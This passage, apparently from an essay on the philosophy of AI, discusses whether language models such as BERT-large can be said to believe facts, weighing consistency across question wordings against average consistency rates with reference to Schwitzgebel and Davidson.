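An average consistency rate can't show whether a model believes a particular fact. BERT-large, for example, was far more consistent about capitals than about owners. A model with a mediocre average may still give the same answer every time for many facts. Schwitzgebel's account likewise considers one person and one belief at a time.

To decide whether a model believes that Redpath died in Edinburgh, researchers could compare the probability of that answer across many wordings of the question. They could also check whether the model denies that she died in London, uses Edinburgh in related tasks, and gives the same answer when irrelevant text mentions another city. Consistency across wordings alone is not enough, because a model that named the same city for everyone would also answer consistently about Redpath.

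A consistently wrong answer can still express a belief. If a model wrongly says that a person died in London however the question is worded, and also reasons as though she did, it is more likely to have a false belief about where she died than a model that switches between cities is to have a true one.

A model's average consistency still matters because beliefs depend on one another. Herrmann and Levinstein cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can make sense of someone's beliefs only if they form a largely coherent system. Schwitzgebel points out that descriptions of belief would have little use if cases like Ellen's and Geraldine's were the norm. If a model's answers changed with the wording on nearly every subject, a few stable answers would be weak grounds for attributing beliefs to it. But a model that answers consistently about most familiar facts can have beliefs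 about them even if it has none about where an obscure painter died.
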